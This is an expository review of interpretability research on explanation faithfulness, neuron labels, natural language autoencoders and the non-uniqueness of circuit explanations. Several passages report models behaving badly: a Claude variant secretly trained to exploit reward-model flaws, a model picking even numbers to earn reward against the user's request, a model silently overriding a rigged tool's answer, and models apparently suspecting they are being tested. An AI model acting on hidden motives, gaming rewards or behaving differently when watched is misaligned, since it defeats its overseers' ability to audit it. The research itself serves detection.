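Ferreira and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Turpin and colleagues that trains a model to acknowledge the cues that affect its answers. The method first identifies these cues with causal tests, then trains the model to acknowledge them before the usual preference training. Ferreira and colleagues warn that later training without similar checks could undo this. Another way to tie a reward to the process is to train a model to describe a network's activations in writing so that a second model can reconstruct the activations from the description.

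Together, these methods show that developers do not always have to choose between plausible and faithful explanations. If a model refuses someone because of low income, an explanation that gives this reason can be both faithful and convincing. But a faithful explanation is unlikely to satisfy this judge when the model refused the person because of their postcode. Developers then have to reward the faithful explanation despite the judge's disapproval or, better still, stop the model from using postcodes.

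### Unfaithfulness that was there already

Approval training cannot be the only cause of unfaithful explanations. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that language models have no access to the process that produces their outputs, so their explanations are unlikely to come from introspection. Claude 3.5 Haiku gives a false account of how it adds numbers, and Anthropic suggests this is because it learned to explain sums by imitating human text, which does not depend on approval either. Explanations can still be informative after approval training, since commercial chatbots' self-explanations in Mayne and colleagues' study helped other models predict the chatbots' behaviour.

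In Ferreira and colleagues' experiment, 24.8% of Llama 3.1 8B's single maths answers had unfaithful explanations before the new training, which added at most 2.4 percentage points. However, Meta had already trained the model on human preferences before releasing it. Some of the original unfaithfulness may therefore come from that earlier training, and the experiment cannot show how much.

To separate the causes, researchers could train two copies of a model that has had no preference training. They would reward one copy only for its answers, and the other for its answers and for human ratings of its explanations. They could then add the same hints to both copies' prompts and compare how often each copy mentioned a hint that had changed its answer. Counting only the changed answers would keep a copy from seeming less faithful just because it relied on hints more often. If the second copy mentioned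 the hints less often, the ratings of its explanations would be the likely cause. If both copies mentioned them equally rarely, the cause would more likely be something they shared, such as learning to explain from human text.

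## Can written labels of neurons and activations be trusted?

Researchers can describe a model's activations in words instead of relying on the model's own explanation, which may leave out a hint that decided its answer. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's newest models, is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only its text may miss more. But these descriptions still have to be written by a person or another language model, and they can sound right without being true.

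### Labels based on the most active inputs

To label a neuron, researchers usually run a large collection of text through the network and pull out the excerpts on which the neuron is most active. A person or a language model then writes down what those excerpts have in common.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that labelling a neuron from the sentences that most activate it can mislead. The researchers looked at the top ten sentences for each of a set of neurons in BERT's last layer. For neuron 221, the pattern in these sentences depended on the collection of text. The top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora asked about the meaning of songs, such as Johnny Cash's "King of the Hill", and alone would have suggested a neuron for song titles. Those from Wikipedia began with dates, such as "On 15 September 1940", and those from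 novels described people taking things out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Across four collections, the researchers found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron.

Two annotators also looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences had activated anything strongly. Both saw a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets from single neurons, but in only 4 of the 29 sets of randomly chosen sentences. They saw patterns about as often in sets from random directions (27 of 33).

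Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this mainly by how BERT arranges sentences. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, and each collection of text occupies its own region of activation space. The ten most extreme sentences in almost any direction are therefore likely to be near one another and share a topic. The pattern is real, but it may come from the collection rather than the neuron, so they recommend testing every label on several collections.

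### Scoring labels automatically

People can't label millions of units by hand. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the work for GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, in three steps:

1. **Explain.** GPT-4 reads excerpts that strongly activate a neuron, along with the activation on each word, and writes a label.
2. **Simulate.** GPT-4 sees only the label and some excerpts, and predicts how active the neuron will be on each word.
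3. **Score.** The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, where 1 is a perfect match.

In its summary of the work, OpenAI reported that most of the 307,200 labels scored poorly and that GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people did. Over 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, which the researchers took to mean that each accounted for most of its neuron's strongest activity. EleutherAI, a research group, later estimated that labelling 1.5 million units of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

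A high score can hide a serious error. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" and has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the label covers is wrong. But the score uses only ten excerpts, five that strongly activate the neuron and five chosen at random. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random ones does is

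1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%.

The wrong label would therefore almost always get a perfect score.

To look for such errors, Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the labels that had scored at least 0.8. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed words and phrases that fitted it and put them in sentences. These words and phrases activated the neuron 64% of the time (precision). The researchers also searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron, and only 50% of those strings fitted the label (recall). One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

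The average F1 score was 0.56, compared with 0 for labels assigned to neurons at random, so GPT-4's labels contained real information. But these were the best 0.6% of labels, and GPT-4's scores did not identify the most accurate of them. The correlation between its scores and F1 was −0.1, although the narrow range of scores, from 0.8 to 1, would have weakened any relationship.

Some labels were also too vague to test properly. More than 30% of labels in the full dataset contained the words "related to". Huang and colleagues also ask whether the label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks. They suggest that a programming language might be a better medium for explanations than English.

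*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) found that researchers still had no agreed way to score labels, and that papers often used different measures without a theoretical justification. The labels may have improved since 2023. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons are easier to describe and predict than most researchers had assumed.

### Do labelled neurons do what their labels suggest?

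Even a label that perfectly predicts when a neuron is active may not describe what the neuron does. Huang and colleagues tested this by intervening on neurons in GPT-2 XL during tasks the model could do reliably, such as completing "The capital of Canada is". If the neurons labelled as responding to locations supply the country, replacing their activations with those from a prompt about France should make the model answer "Paris".

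The researchers swapped increasing shares of the neurons in a layer, starting with those whose labels best matched the concept. For most tasks, these neurons had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Neurons labelled as responding to numbers had more effect than random ones, but much less than neurons the researchers had selected directly by their activations on the words in the task. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons selected this way accounted for 80% of the effect. The network therefore contained neurons with the right effects, but the labels were little help in finding them.

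Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour. This result counts against claims that one neuron alone stores a concept. It doesn't prove that a neuron has nothing to do with the concept, because other neurons may carry the same information and compensate for the change.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examine what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pushes the model towards the word "John", both when the question is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic label based on the neuron's activations doesn't include "John". The two questions have little in common, so someone who looked only at the inputs could easily conclude that the neuron had no clear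 role.

### Labels for a network that has learned nothing

Many researchers label *features* instead of neurons. They find these features with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns a long list of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a high label score means that a feature reflects something the model has learned. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights, which can't predict text.

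Llama 3.1 70B wrote the labels. To score them, it used each label to classify whether the marked words in an excerpt had activated the feature. In many settings, features of the random models scored about as well as features of the trained ones. Scores fell to around chance only in a control that fed the network new random numbers for each word every time it appeared.

The control suggests that a feature in an ordinary network with random weights can respond to a particular word because that word always enters as the same numbers and the layers preserve enough of this information. Heap and colleagues found that features of the random models tended to activate on only one or a few words. "The word 'bank'" could be an accurate label for such a feature, even though the network has learned nothing about banks. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which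 suggests more abstract concepts, but the label scores did not capture this difference.

Heap and colleagues' result means that researchers can't cite a high average score as evidence that they have found parts of a learned computation unless they also show that a random network scores lower. Heap and colleagues don't claim that features of trained models are meaningless, and the gap between trained and random models was larger for the smallest models.

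### Translating whole activations into text

A label describes one unit across many inputs, whereas *natural language autoencoders*, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, describe everything the network has computed at one layer and one point in the text. The announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), presents this as a method that "does speak for itself", because people can read its output without further analysis.

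Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how it works. It uses two further copies of the language model under study. The *verbaliser* receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The *reconstructor* sees only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the loss

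L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²,

where h is the original list of numbers, ĥ is the rebuilt list, and ‖h − ĥ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between them. The researchers report the result as the *fraction of variance explained*,

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always answered h̄ would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. Their autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached 0.6 to 0.8.

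The loss doesn't require the text to be readable or true. When the researchers started with unmodified copies of the model, the verbaliser wrote nonsense. So they first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had read passages of text and guessed what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. This initial training alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. During the main training, a penalty kept the verbaliser's writing close to the style it had learned from the summaries.

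The verbaliser's text has led researchers to discoveries. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in other languages. In one case where it answered in Russian, the verbaliser's text kept mentioning Russian, even before the word "vodka" in the user's message. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected faulty training data, and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

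Tests on models trained to hide a secret are also encouraging. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used models that other researchers had trained to conceal a secret word. They gave the verbaliser the difference between each model's activations and those of the original model, and its text revealed the word for most of the models.

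### Which claims are false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to split the verbaliser's text into separate claims and check them against the passage Opus 4.6 had been processing. Claims about the general theme were true most often. Zhang and Turner, who later trained similar autoencoders on a smaller model, give the rates as 64% for themes, 28% for named people or things and 24% for details such as quotations.

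Most false claims were related to the passage. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a specific source that the passage did not mention. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, although the verbaliser's text became more useful on other tests.

These figures cover only claims about the passage, which anyone can check. The verbaliser also makes claims about what the model intends or suspects, and nobody knows how often those are wrong.

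### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a good reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to recover the activation. Suppose the verbaliser writes that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. Mentioning those words may be enough to identify the activation. If so, the reconstruction would be just as good without the part about softening bad news, and it might be just as good if that part were replaced with a false purpose, such as estimating the reader's social class.

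In practice, changing the text usually changes the reconstruction a little, as Šekrst and Geld accept. But the change depends on which activations the reconstructor has learned to associate with the words. If the verbaliser always wrote "estimating social class" for this state, the reconstructor would learn to associate the phrase with that state, and the false statement would improve the score.

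There is evidence that text can identify an activation without describing it well. Chalnev, who independently invented a similar method, found that the verbaliser's text was enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) quotes Chalnev as saying that this result mostly confirms "that the cycle is working, not that the descriptions are good".

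### Training that starts from false descriptions

Zhang and Turner tested what happens when the descriptions used at the start of training are false. They used Anthropic's released code to train two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model. One began with Claude's ordinary guesses about what the model's activations represented. For the other, they told Claude to write false statements related to each passage. The rest of the training was the same. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the claims that each autoencoder's verbaliser made about 1,000 new passages.

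| | Ordinary descriptions | False descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained, before main training | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained, after main training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims true of the text, before main training | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims true of the text, after main training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Zhang and Turner call a claim "plausible" if it is true of the text. When they report that 99.3% of the second verbaliser's statements were "implausible", they mean that the statements were false, not that readers would find them unconvincing.

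The second autoencoder almost caught up on reconstruction, though its text remained nearly all false. Zhang and Turner suggest two reasons. First, Claude almost always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, even when it made things up, and that word matters a great deal for reconstruction. An autoencoder trained only on the paragraph about the end of the passage reached an FVE of 0.67. Second, the false statements may have varied with the passage in a regular way. If the verbaliser described every recipe as a manual on dog breeding, for example, the reconstructor could learn that "dog breeding" means a recipe.

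Training did remove text that carried no information. In another version, every starting description ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbaliser stopped writing it within the first 100 steps of the main training. The loss penalises wasted words, but not false statements that help the reconstructor.

The experiment used one small model and a fifth of the documents Anthropic used. Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 was right much more often than even the ordinary version in this experiment, so the percentages probably don't carry over to larger models. It also had a lower FVE, 0.61, which is further evidence that FVE is a poor measure of whether the text is true. The results also suggest that the truth of the text depends heavily on the descriptions used at the start. This is a concern for claims about a model's thoughts because, unlike with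 claims about a passage, nobody has true descriptions to start from.

### Repetition, deletion and independent checks

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't treat a good reconstruction as proof that the text is true, and they suggest ways to judge individual claims. One is to run the verbaliser at several nearby points in a passage, because claims that appeared repeatedly were more likely to be true. Repetition is weaker evidence for claims about the model's thoughts, because a verbaliser that had learned to attach the wrong purpose to a state would repeat the mistake wherever the state appeared.

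Another test is to delete a claim and measure how much worse the reconstruction becomes. Deleting true claims did more damage on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. Deleting false claims related to the passage also did more damage than deleting unrelated false ones. Šekrst and Geld argue that this would be expected if the reconstructor responds to how close the words are to the topic, and true claims are usually the closest.

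The researchers mainly reply that people should use the text to form hypotheses and then check them in other ways. In one test, they rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The verbaliser's text suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. The researchers then traced the model's features, much as Lindsey and colleagues had done for 36 + 59, and found that the model had worked out the answer beforehand.

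Hypotheses can be valuable even if many are wrong. Anthropic had AI agents investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had secretly trained to exploit flaws in reward models. Agents that could use the autoencoder discovered this motive 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Agents without the autoencoder succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for looking inside the model.

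Šekrst and Geld accept this use of the text, but point out that checks are hardest to find where people most need them. Anthropic could grade the agents because it had planted the motive, but nobody has a known answer to check against for a released model that might have a hidden motive.

### Changing the rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse"

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the text to intervene on the model. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally completed with a line ending in "rabbit". At the end of the first line, the verbaliser's text already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers then:

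1. changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the text, along with related words such as "carrots" to "cheese";
2. had the reconstructor turn both the original and the edited text into activations;
3. subtracted one from the other, and added the difference to the model's real activation at the end of the first line.

When this change was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit". The intervention worked about half the time. The most common endings were "mouse" and "house", and some of the other lines were garbled.

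This is evidence that the words in the text correspond to directions that affect the output. It is weaker evidence that the model had been planning to write "rabbit", because adding a "mouse" direction might make any model more likely to write "mouse", whatever it had planned. When the researchers replaced the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. The same replacement consistently changed the rhyme in Haiku 3.5, at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located its planning.

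In a second experiment, the edited text did not contain the desired answer. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt showed that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbaliser's text and added the resulting difference to the activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random change of the same kind had less effect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the text captured the model's belief about what would earn a reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the change may simply have acted like a new instruction. The behaviour was also fragile and did not seem to occur in the public version of the model.

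### Which tests bear on what a state does

OpenAI's summary gives an example of a label that doesn't explain a neuron's purpose. A neuron that is active on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help the model count sentences. The label "full stops" would fit both cases equally well, and simulation would give it the same score. A natural language autoencoder might mention either purpose and still rebuild the activation well.

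*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tests whether each of the verbaliser's claims is true of the activation, which is stricter than scoring the whole text by its reconstruction. But the paper explicitly does not assess whether a claim describes what the model goes on to compute, so a claim could pass the test and still give the wrong purpose for the full-stop neuron.

A researcher has to change the neuron's activation to find out its purpose. They could switch it on mid-sentence and see whether the model capitalizes the next word, then ask the model how many sentences it has read and see whether the number goes up. Each purpose would lead to a different result, so the test can show that a label is wrong. Šekrst and Geld propose a similar check for natural language autoencoders, in which researchers would edit only the part of the text that describes a state's purpose. If the reconstruction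 stayed the same, the score would not support that part. If it changed, they could add the difference to the model's activation, as in the rhyme experiment, and see whether the model behaved as the edited text predicted.

Claims that a model suspects it is being tested are harder to check. The verbaliser's text suggested this on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations. The rate rose or fell as expected when the researchers strengthened or weakened directions linked to being tested, and it tended to fall when they rewrote the tests to look more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that a state merely responding to artificial-looking prompts would have shown the same pattern.

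Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by using real requests that look like benchmark questions and tests that look like ordinary messages. They would then have to weaken the state and see whether the model behaved differently. If the model behaved well in a safety test only while the state was active, that would be evidence that the state affected its behaviour, whether or not "suspicion" was the right label.

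## Is there a single correct description of what a network computes?

Interventions can show that a description of a network is wrong, but several descriptions may be consistent with the results. Jacovi and Goldberg's phrase "true reasoning process" suggests that each model has exactly one such process. If two conflicting descriptions pass every test equally well, researchers can't say which is faithful.

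Different descriptions of the same network are often compatible. "Llama-3.1-8B adds 8 and 6, then converts 14 to February" can be true alongside a list of the neurons that do the adding, because the list only gives more detail. The problem is when descriptions at the same level of detail disagree. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but give different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

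### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues looked for incompatible explanations in a network small enough to search exhaustively. It takes two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. The network has two layers of three neurons each between the inputs and the output. The researchers considered only explanations made of logic gates, such as AND and OR.

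The researchers first looked for circuits and then interpreted them, as is common in circuit research. They tested every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then listed the consistent ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

They also worked in the other direction, from algorithm to network. They tried only two algorithms, but found 159 mappings with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

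In another network of the same size, the algorithms that passed included

(A or B) and not (A and B)

and

not ((A and B) or not (A or B)).

The first formula checks that at least one input is 1 and that not both are. The second computes whether the inputs are the same, a step the first lacks, and then reverses the answer. Still, each follows from the other by a basic rule of logic, so one could fairly call them two versions of one algorithm.

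The readings of individual neurons conflict more clearly. One circuit in this network had 24 readings. In half of them, one neuron computes "at most one input is 1", and in the other half the same neuron computes "no input is 1". The reading depends on where the researcher puts the cut-off between activations that count as 0 and those that count as 1.

| Inputs | Neuron's activation | Value with a cut-off of −0.003 | Value with a cut-off of 0.321 |
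|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | above both cut-offs | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | between the cut-offs | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | below both cut-offs | 0 | 0 |
| Resulting description | | "at most one input is 1" | "no input is 1" |

A neighbouring neuron can be read in the same two ways, and the two neurons have different readings in all 24 cases. They can therefore swap roles and still pass the test.

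In the table, the neuron's activation separates inputs with no 1s, one 1 and two 1s, so a variable with three values could describe it without any choice of cut-off. Méloux and colleagues allowed only variables with two values, and at least some of the conflict comes from that restriction. But the restriction didn't produce the 85 circuits, because the researchers found those before they interpreted any neurons.

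The number of valid explanations grows quickly with network size. When Méloux and colleagues increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks with no valid explanation. The circuit figures are underestimates because the search skipped the largest circuits. Fewer than 2% of networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

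Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. The researchers had expected this, because a network that performs more tasks has less spare capacity. A language model performs a huge number of tasks, so its explanations might be less ambiguous than its size suggests, but nobody can count those explanations. A network larger than the logic-gate ones, trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, contained 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

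### Different circuits in language models

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can search the same model repeatedly and compare the results. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by predicting D after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers varied how common the words were in the training data and extracted 75 circuits.

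The circuits contained different connections but did nearly the same thing. Connections that appeared only in circuits for rare words also helped with common words, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most of the circuits shared were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search method returns one of a set of interchangeable circuits. To check their tests, they trained small networks to use different components for two different rules, and the tests detected the difference.

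Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, found much less agreement in GPT-2 small. The task was to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with the right name. Mahale varied seven choices an analyst has to make, such as how to disable a component and how to score the result, using only settings from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced circuits, each of which Mahale converted into a short statement about how the model works. Two combinations chosen at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time.

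The most common statement, from 41% of the combinations, attributed the behaviour to many components, mostly in early layers. The next, from 28%, attributed it to a few components, mostly in late layers. Mahale calls these contradictory, but they describe circuits of very different sizes. The few most important connections could be near the output even if most of the connections that matter are near the input. When Mahale compared only the locations of circuits of equal size, disagreement fell to 27%.

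That is still a lot for Mahale's purpose, the documentation European Union law requires for high-risk AI systems, because two competent auditors could file different accounts of the same model. The circuits weren't interchangeable either, since knowing what one got right barely helped predict what another would. The study covers one model and one task, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. Ambiguity may also depend on the question. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of reported groups of neurons in three families of language models, and found that alternatives were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

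### Why any algorithm can fit any network

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* raises a more general problem. It proves that if researchers can use any reversible mapping between a network's states and an algorithm's variables, they can match any algorithm for a task to any network that does the task. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs could appear in a list, even an endless one, as all strings of text could.
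- Different inputs produce different states at every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- At every layer, there is some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network gives the correct answers.

The theorem holds because the mapping itself can perform the algorithm's computation. Suppose a network does the hierarchical equality task on two pairs of objects but never records whether the first pair matches. Its state on A A B C still differs from its state on every other input, so a complicated enough mapping can assign that state the label "first pair same".

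A researcher now swaps the label "first pair different" from D E F F into A A B C, which changes the algorithm's answer to "true". No real input has this label together with all the other details of A A B C, so the mapping can translate the combination into any network state, including one that makes the network output "true". The network then appears to follow the algorithm, although the record of the first pair existed only in the mapping.

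The paper also tested this on the name-completion task. The algorithm records the order in which the names appear and uses it to choose the answer. With neural networks as mappings, the researchers reached an IIA of 100% on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. This goes further than the theorem, which assumes that the model answers correctly. The largest model they tested, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but their most complex mapping fitted the algorithm to it almost perfectly at every stage of training.

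### The reply from generalisation

Philosophers had already faced a similar problem. On one view, a physical system runs a program if its states can be mapped to the program's. Hilary Putnam, in 1988, and John Searle, in 1992, argued that this makes the idea of running a program trivial, because almost anything would then run almost any program. Searle's example was a wall running a word processor. David Chalmers and others replied that the system's parts must also have the right causes and effects. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard point out that the new theorem is a stronger version of the old argument, because its mappings correctly predict the effects of interventions.

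They are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm if a mapping gives researchers perfect control over the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every such claim is a good explanation.

Their example is a system that does hierarchical equality another way. It records whether the first pair matches, then works out the final answer from all four objects in one step. It never records whether the second pair matches, but a mapping can calculate that from the first record and the answer. For example, if the first pair matches and the answer is "true", the second pair must match too. With this mapping, the system implements the algorithm that keeps a record for each pair. Many people would still say that the system doesn't really work that way.

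Geiger, Harding and Icard think this intuition is about explanation. People usually want to know what a system will do in situations they haven't tested. Suppose a child can do the task with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. If the child does it by recording "same" or "different" for each pair, they should also manage with arrows, as long as they can tell up from down. A mapping that works only for the shapes and faces already tested gives no reason to expect this.

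The name-completion experiment supports their reply. The mappings had low IIA on names that were not in their training data. They did work on new sentences with familiar names, so a weaker test of generalisation that used only such sentences would not have revealed the problem. Geiger, Harding and Icard also cite 2025 research by Huang and colleagues, in which variables found with linear mappings helped predict how a model would handle variations on a task, such as a price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

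Testing rival explanations on new inputs can't always settle which is correct. The XOR network has only four possible inputs, apart from a small amount of added noise, and all the rival explanations predict the right output for each, so no new input could distinguish between them.

### Would linear mappings solve the problem?

The theorem depends on very flexible mappings, so a natural response is to allow only linear ones, as distributed alignment search does. In the name-completion experiment, linear mappings came close to perfect IIA only for the fully trained model, so they distinguished a network that could do the task from one with random weights.

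Linear mappings can miss variables that a network stores in other ways. Researchers have found small recurrent networks that store sequences non-linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no such case in a pretrained large language model, but they expected researchers to need mappings for more complex arrangements.

A more serious problem is that linear mappings can also create variables that the network doesn't use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show how. Suppose part of a language model's state is a number *g*, which is −1 for a man and +1 for a woman, and nothing later in the model uses it. Another number, *n*, determines the verb. The model writes "is" if *n* is negative and "are" if it is positive, and *n* is −0.5 for any singular subject. A researcher now describes the state with two new variables,

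u = g + n and v = g − n.

For "The man next to the counter", u is −1.5 and v is −0.5. For "The woman next to the counter", u is 0.5. If the researcher swaps the woman's u into the man's sentence and leaves v alone, then

n = (u − v) / 2 = (0.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.5,

so the model writes "The man next to the counter are". The swap makes it look as if the subject's gender controls whether the verb is plural, when in fact the model ignores *g*.

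Sutter and colleagues found a mapping of this kind in Pythia-1b, a language model that handles both gender and number well. The mapping was only slightly more flexible than the rotations that distributed alignment search uses. Rotations alone had a weaker and less consistent effect, but Sutter and colleagues prove that rotations can produce the same illusion under stricter conditions.

Sutter and colleagues found a state in Llama-3.1-8B that seemed to record whether to carry a 1 when adding two-digit numbers. If it did, replacing the state for 27 + 64 with the one from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Swaps like this often worked. But when they removed the state altogether, the model's accuracy on two-digit additions fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Someone who relied on the swaps could easily have thought they had discovered that the model adds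 by the school method.

The removal test isn't conclusive, because the model could keep the same information elsewhere or have finished using it by that layer. But the researchers also doubted that the model used the carry because the direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. For a variable that the model probably does use, whether the subject is singular or plural, the two directions could line up. Linear mappings are therefore a useful safeguard, but researchers also need to check whether the model depends on the variable they have found.

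### Accepting several explanations

Researchers could also stop expecting a single correct description. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world differently but make identical predictions. If researchers need explanations only to predict or control a network, any explanation that lets them do so may be good enough.

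This works for a developer who only wants to change a model's output. It is riskier if the explanations will guide decisions about new cases, because explanations that fit the same data equally well can have very different implications for unseen data, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns. It also doesn't help an inspector who wants to know whether a bank's model uses postcodes, if it does according to one explanation but not according to another.

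Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that evidence can narrow the possibilities to a set of explanations that the available tests can't tell apart, and that researchers should say what that set is. They compare such explanations to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Likewise, a new test may distinguish explanations that seem equivalent today.

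In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two explanations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. From this definition they developed a way to test whether two models work alike, even if nobody knows how either works.

They make variants of each model by altering parts that don't matter for the task. They then compare the models' internal states, measuring how well a linear formula can convert one set into the other. In each of *n* rounds, they check for each of the two models whether it is closer to its own variant than to the other model. If *s* is the number of times that it is, the score is

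1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the models work differently, each is always closer to its own variant, so *s* is 2*n* and the score is 0. If they work alike, each is closer to its own variant about half the time, so *s* is close to *n* and the score is close to 1.

Sun and Toneva tested the method on networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks from each. Pairs of networks from the same program scored high. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. On the name-completion task, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier research that found different circuits in the two families.

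The definition still depends on the researcher's choices. Sun and Toneva show that it works only for a fixed level of detail and a fixed class of mappings. With unrestricted mappings, almost every network would implement almost every explanation, and the differences would disappear. For language models, the researcher also needs a known circuit to decide which parts are safe to alter, and a model may have many circuits.

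### Making researchers state their assumptions

Since these choices affect the conclusion, some researchers want papers to state them. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) propose rules modelled on economics, where researchers who make causal claims must state the assumptions under which their data support them. A paper on a network's inner workings would state in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim, and name the method that supports the claim. It would list its assumptions in a numbered section, test each one or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if the main ones were false.

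Their slogan is "validation is not identification". A high IIA validates an explanation, because the swaps had the predicted effects, but it doesn't identify the explanation as the right one. The search may have found a mapping that works for the wrong reason, as in the example of gender and verbs.

Lin and Liu support the proposal with two audits, and report that none of the papers they examined had a section on these assumptions. The larger audit, of 30 papers, is weak evidence because its assessors read only abstracts and basic details, where such a section wouldn't appear. The smaller audit searched the main text, but it covered ten papers that Lin and Liu had chosen themselves, and six of those discussed some of their assumptions. The case for disclosure doesn't depend on these counts, because readers can't judge a claim about how a network works without knowing which alternatives the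 researchers ruled out.

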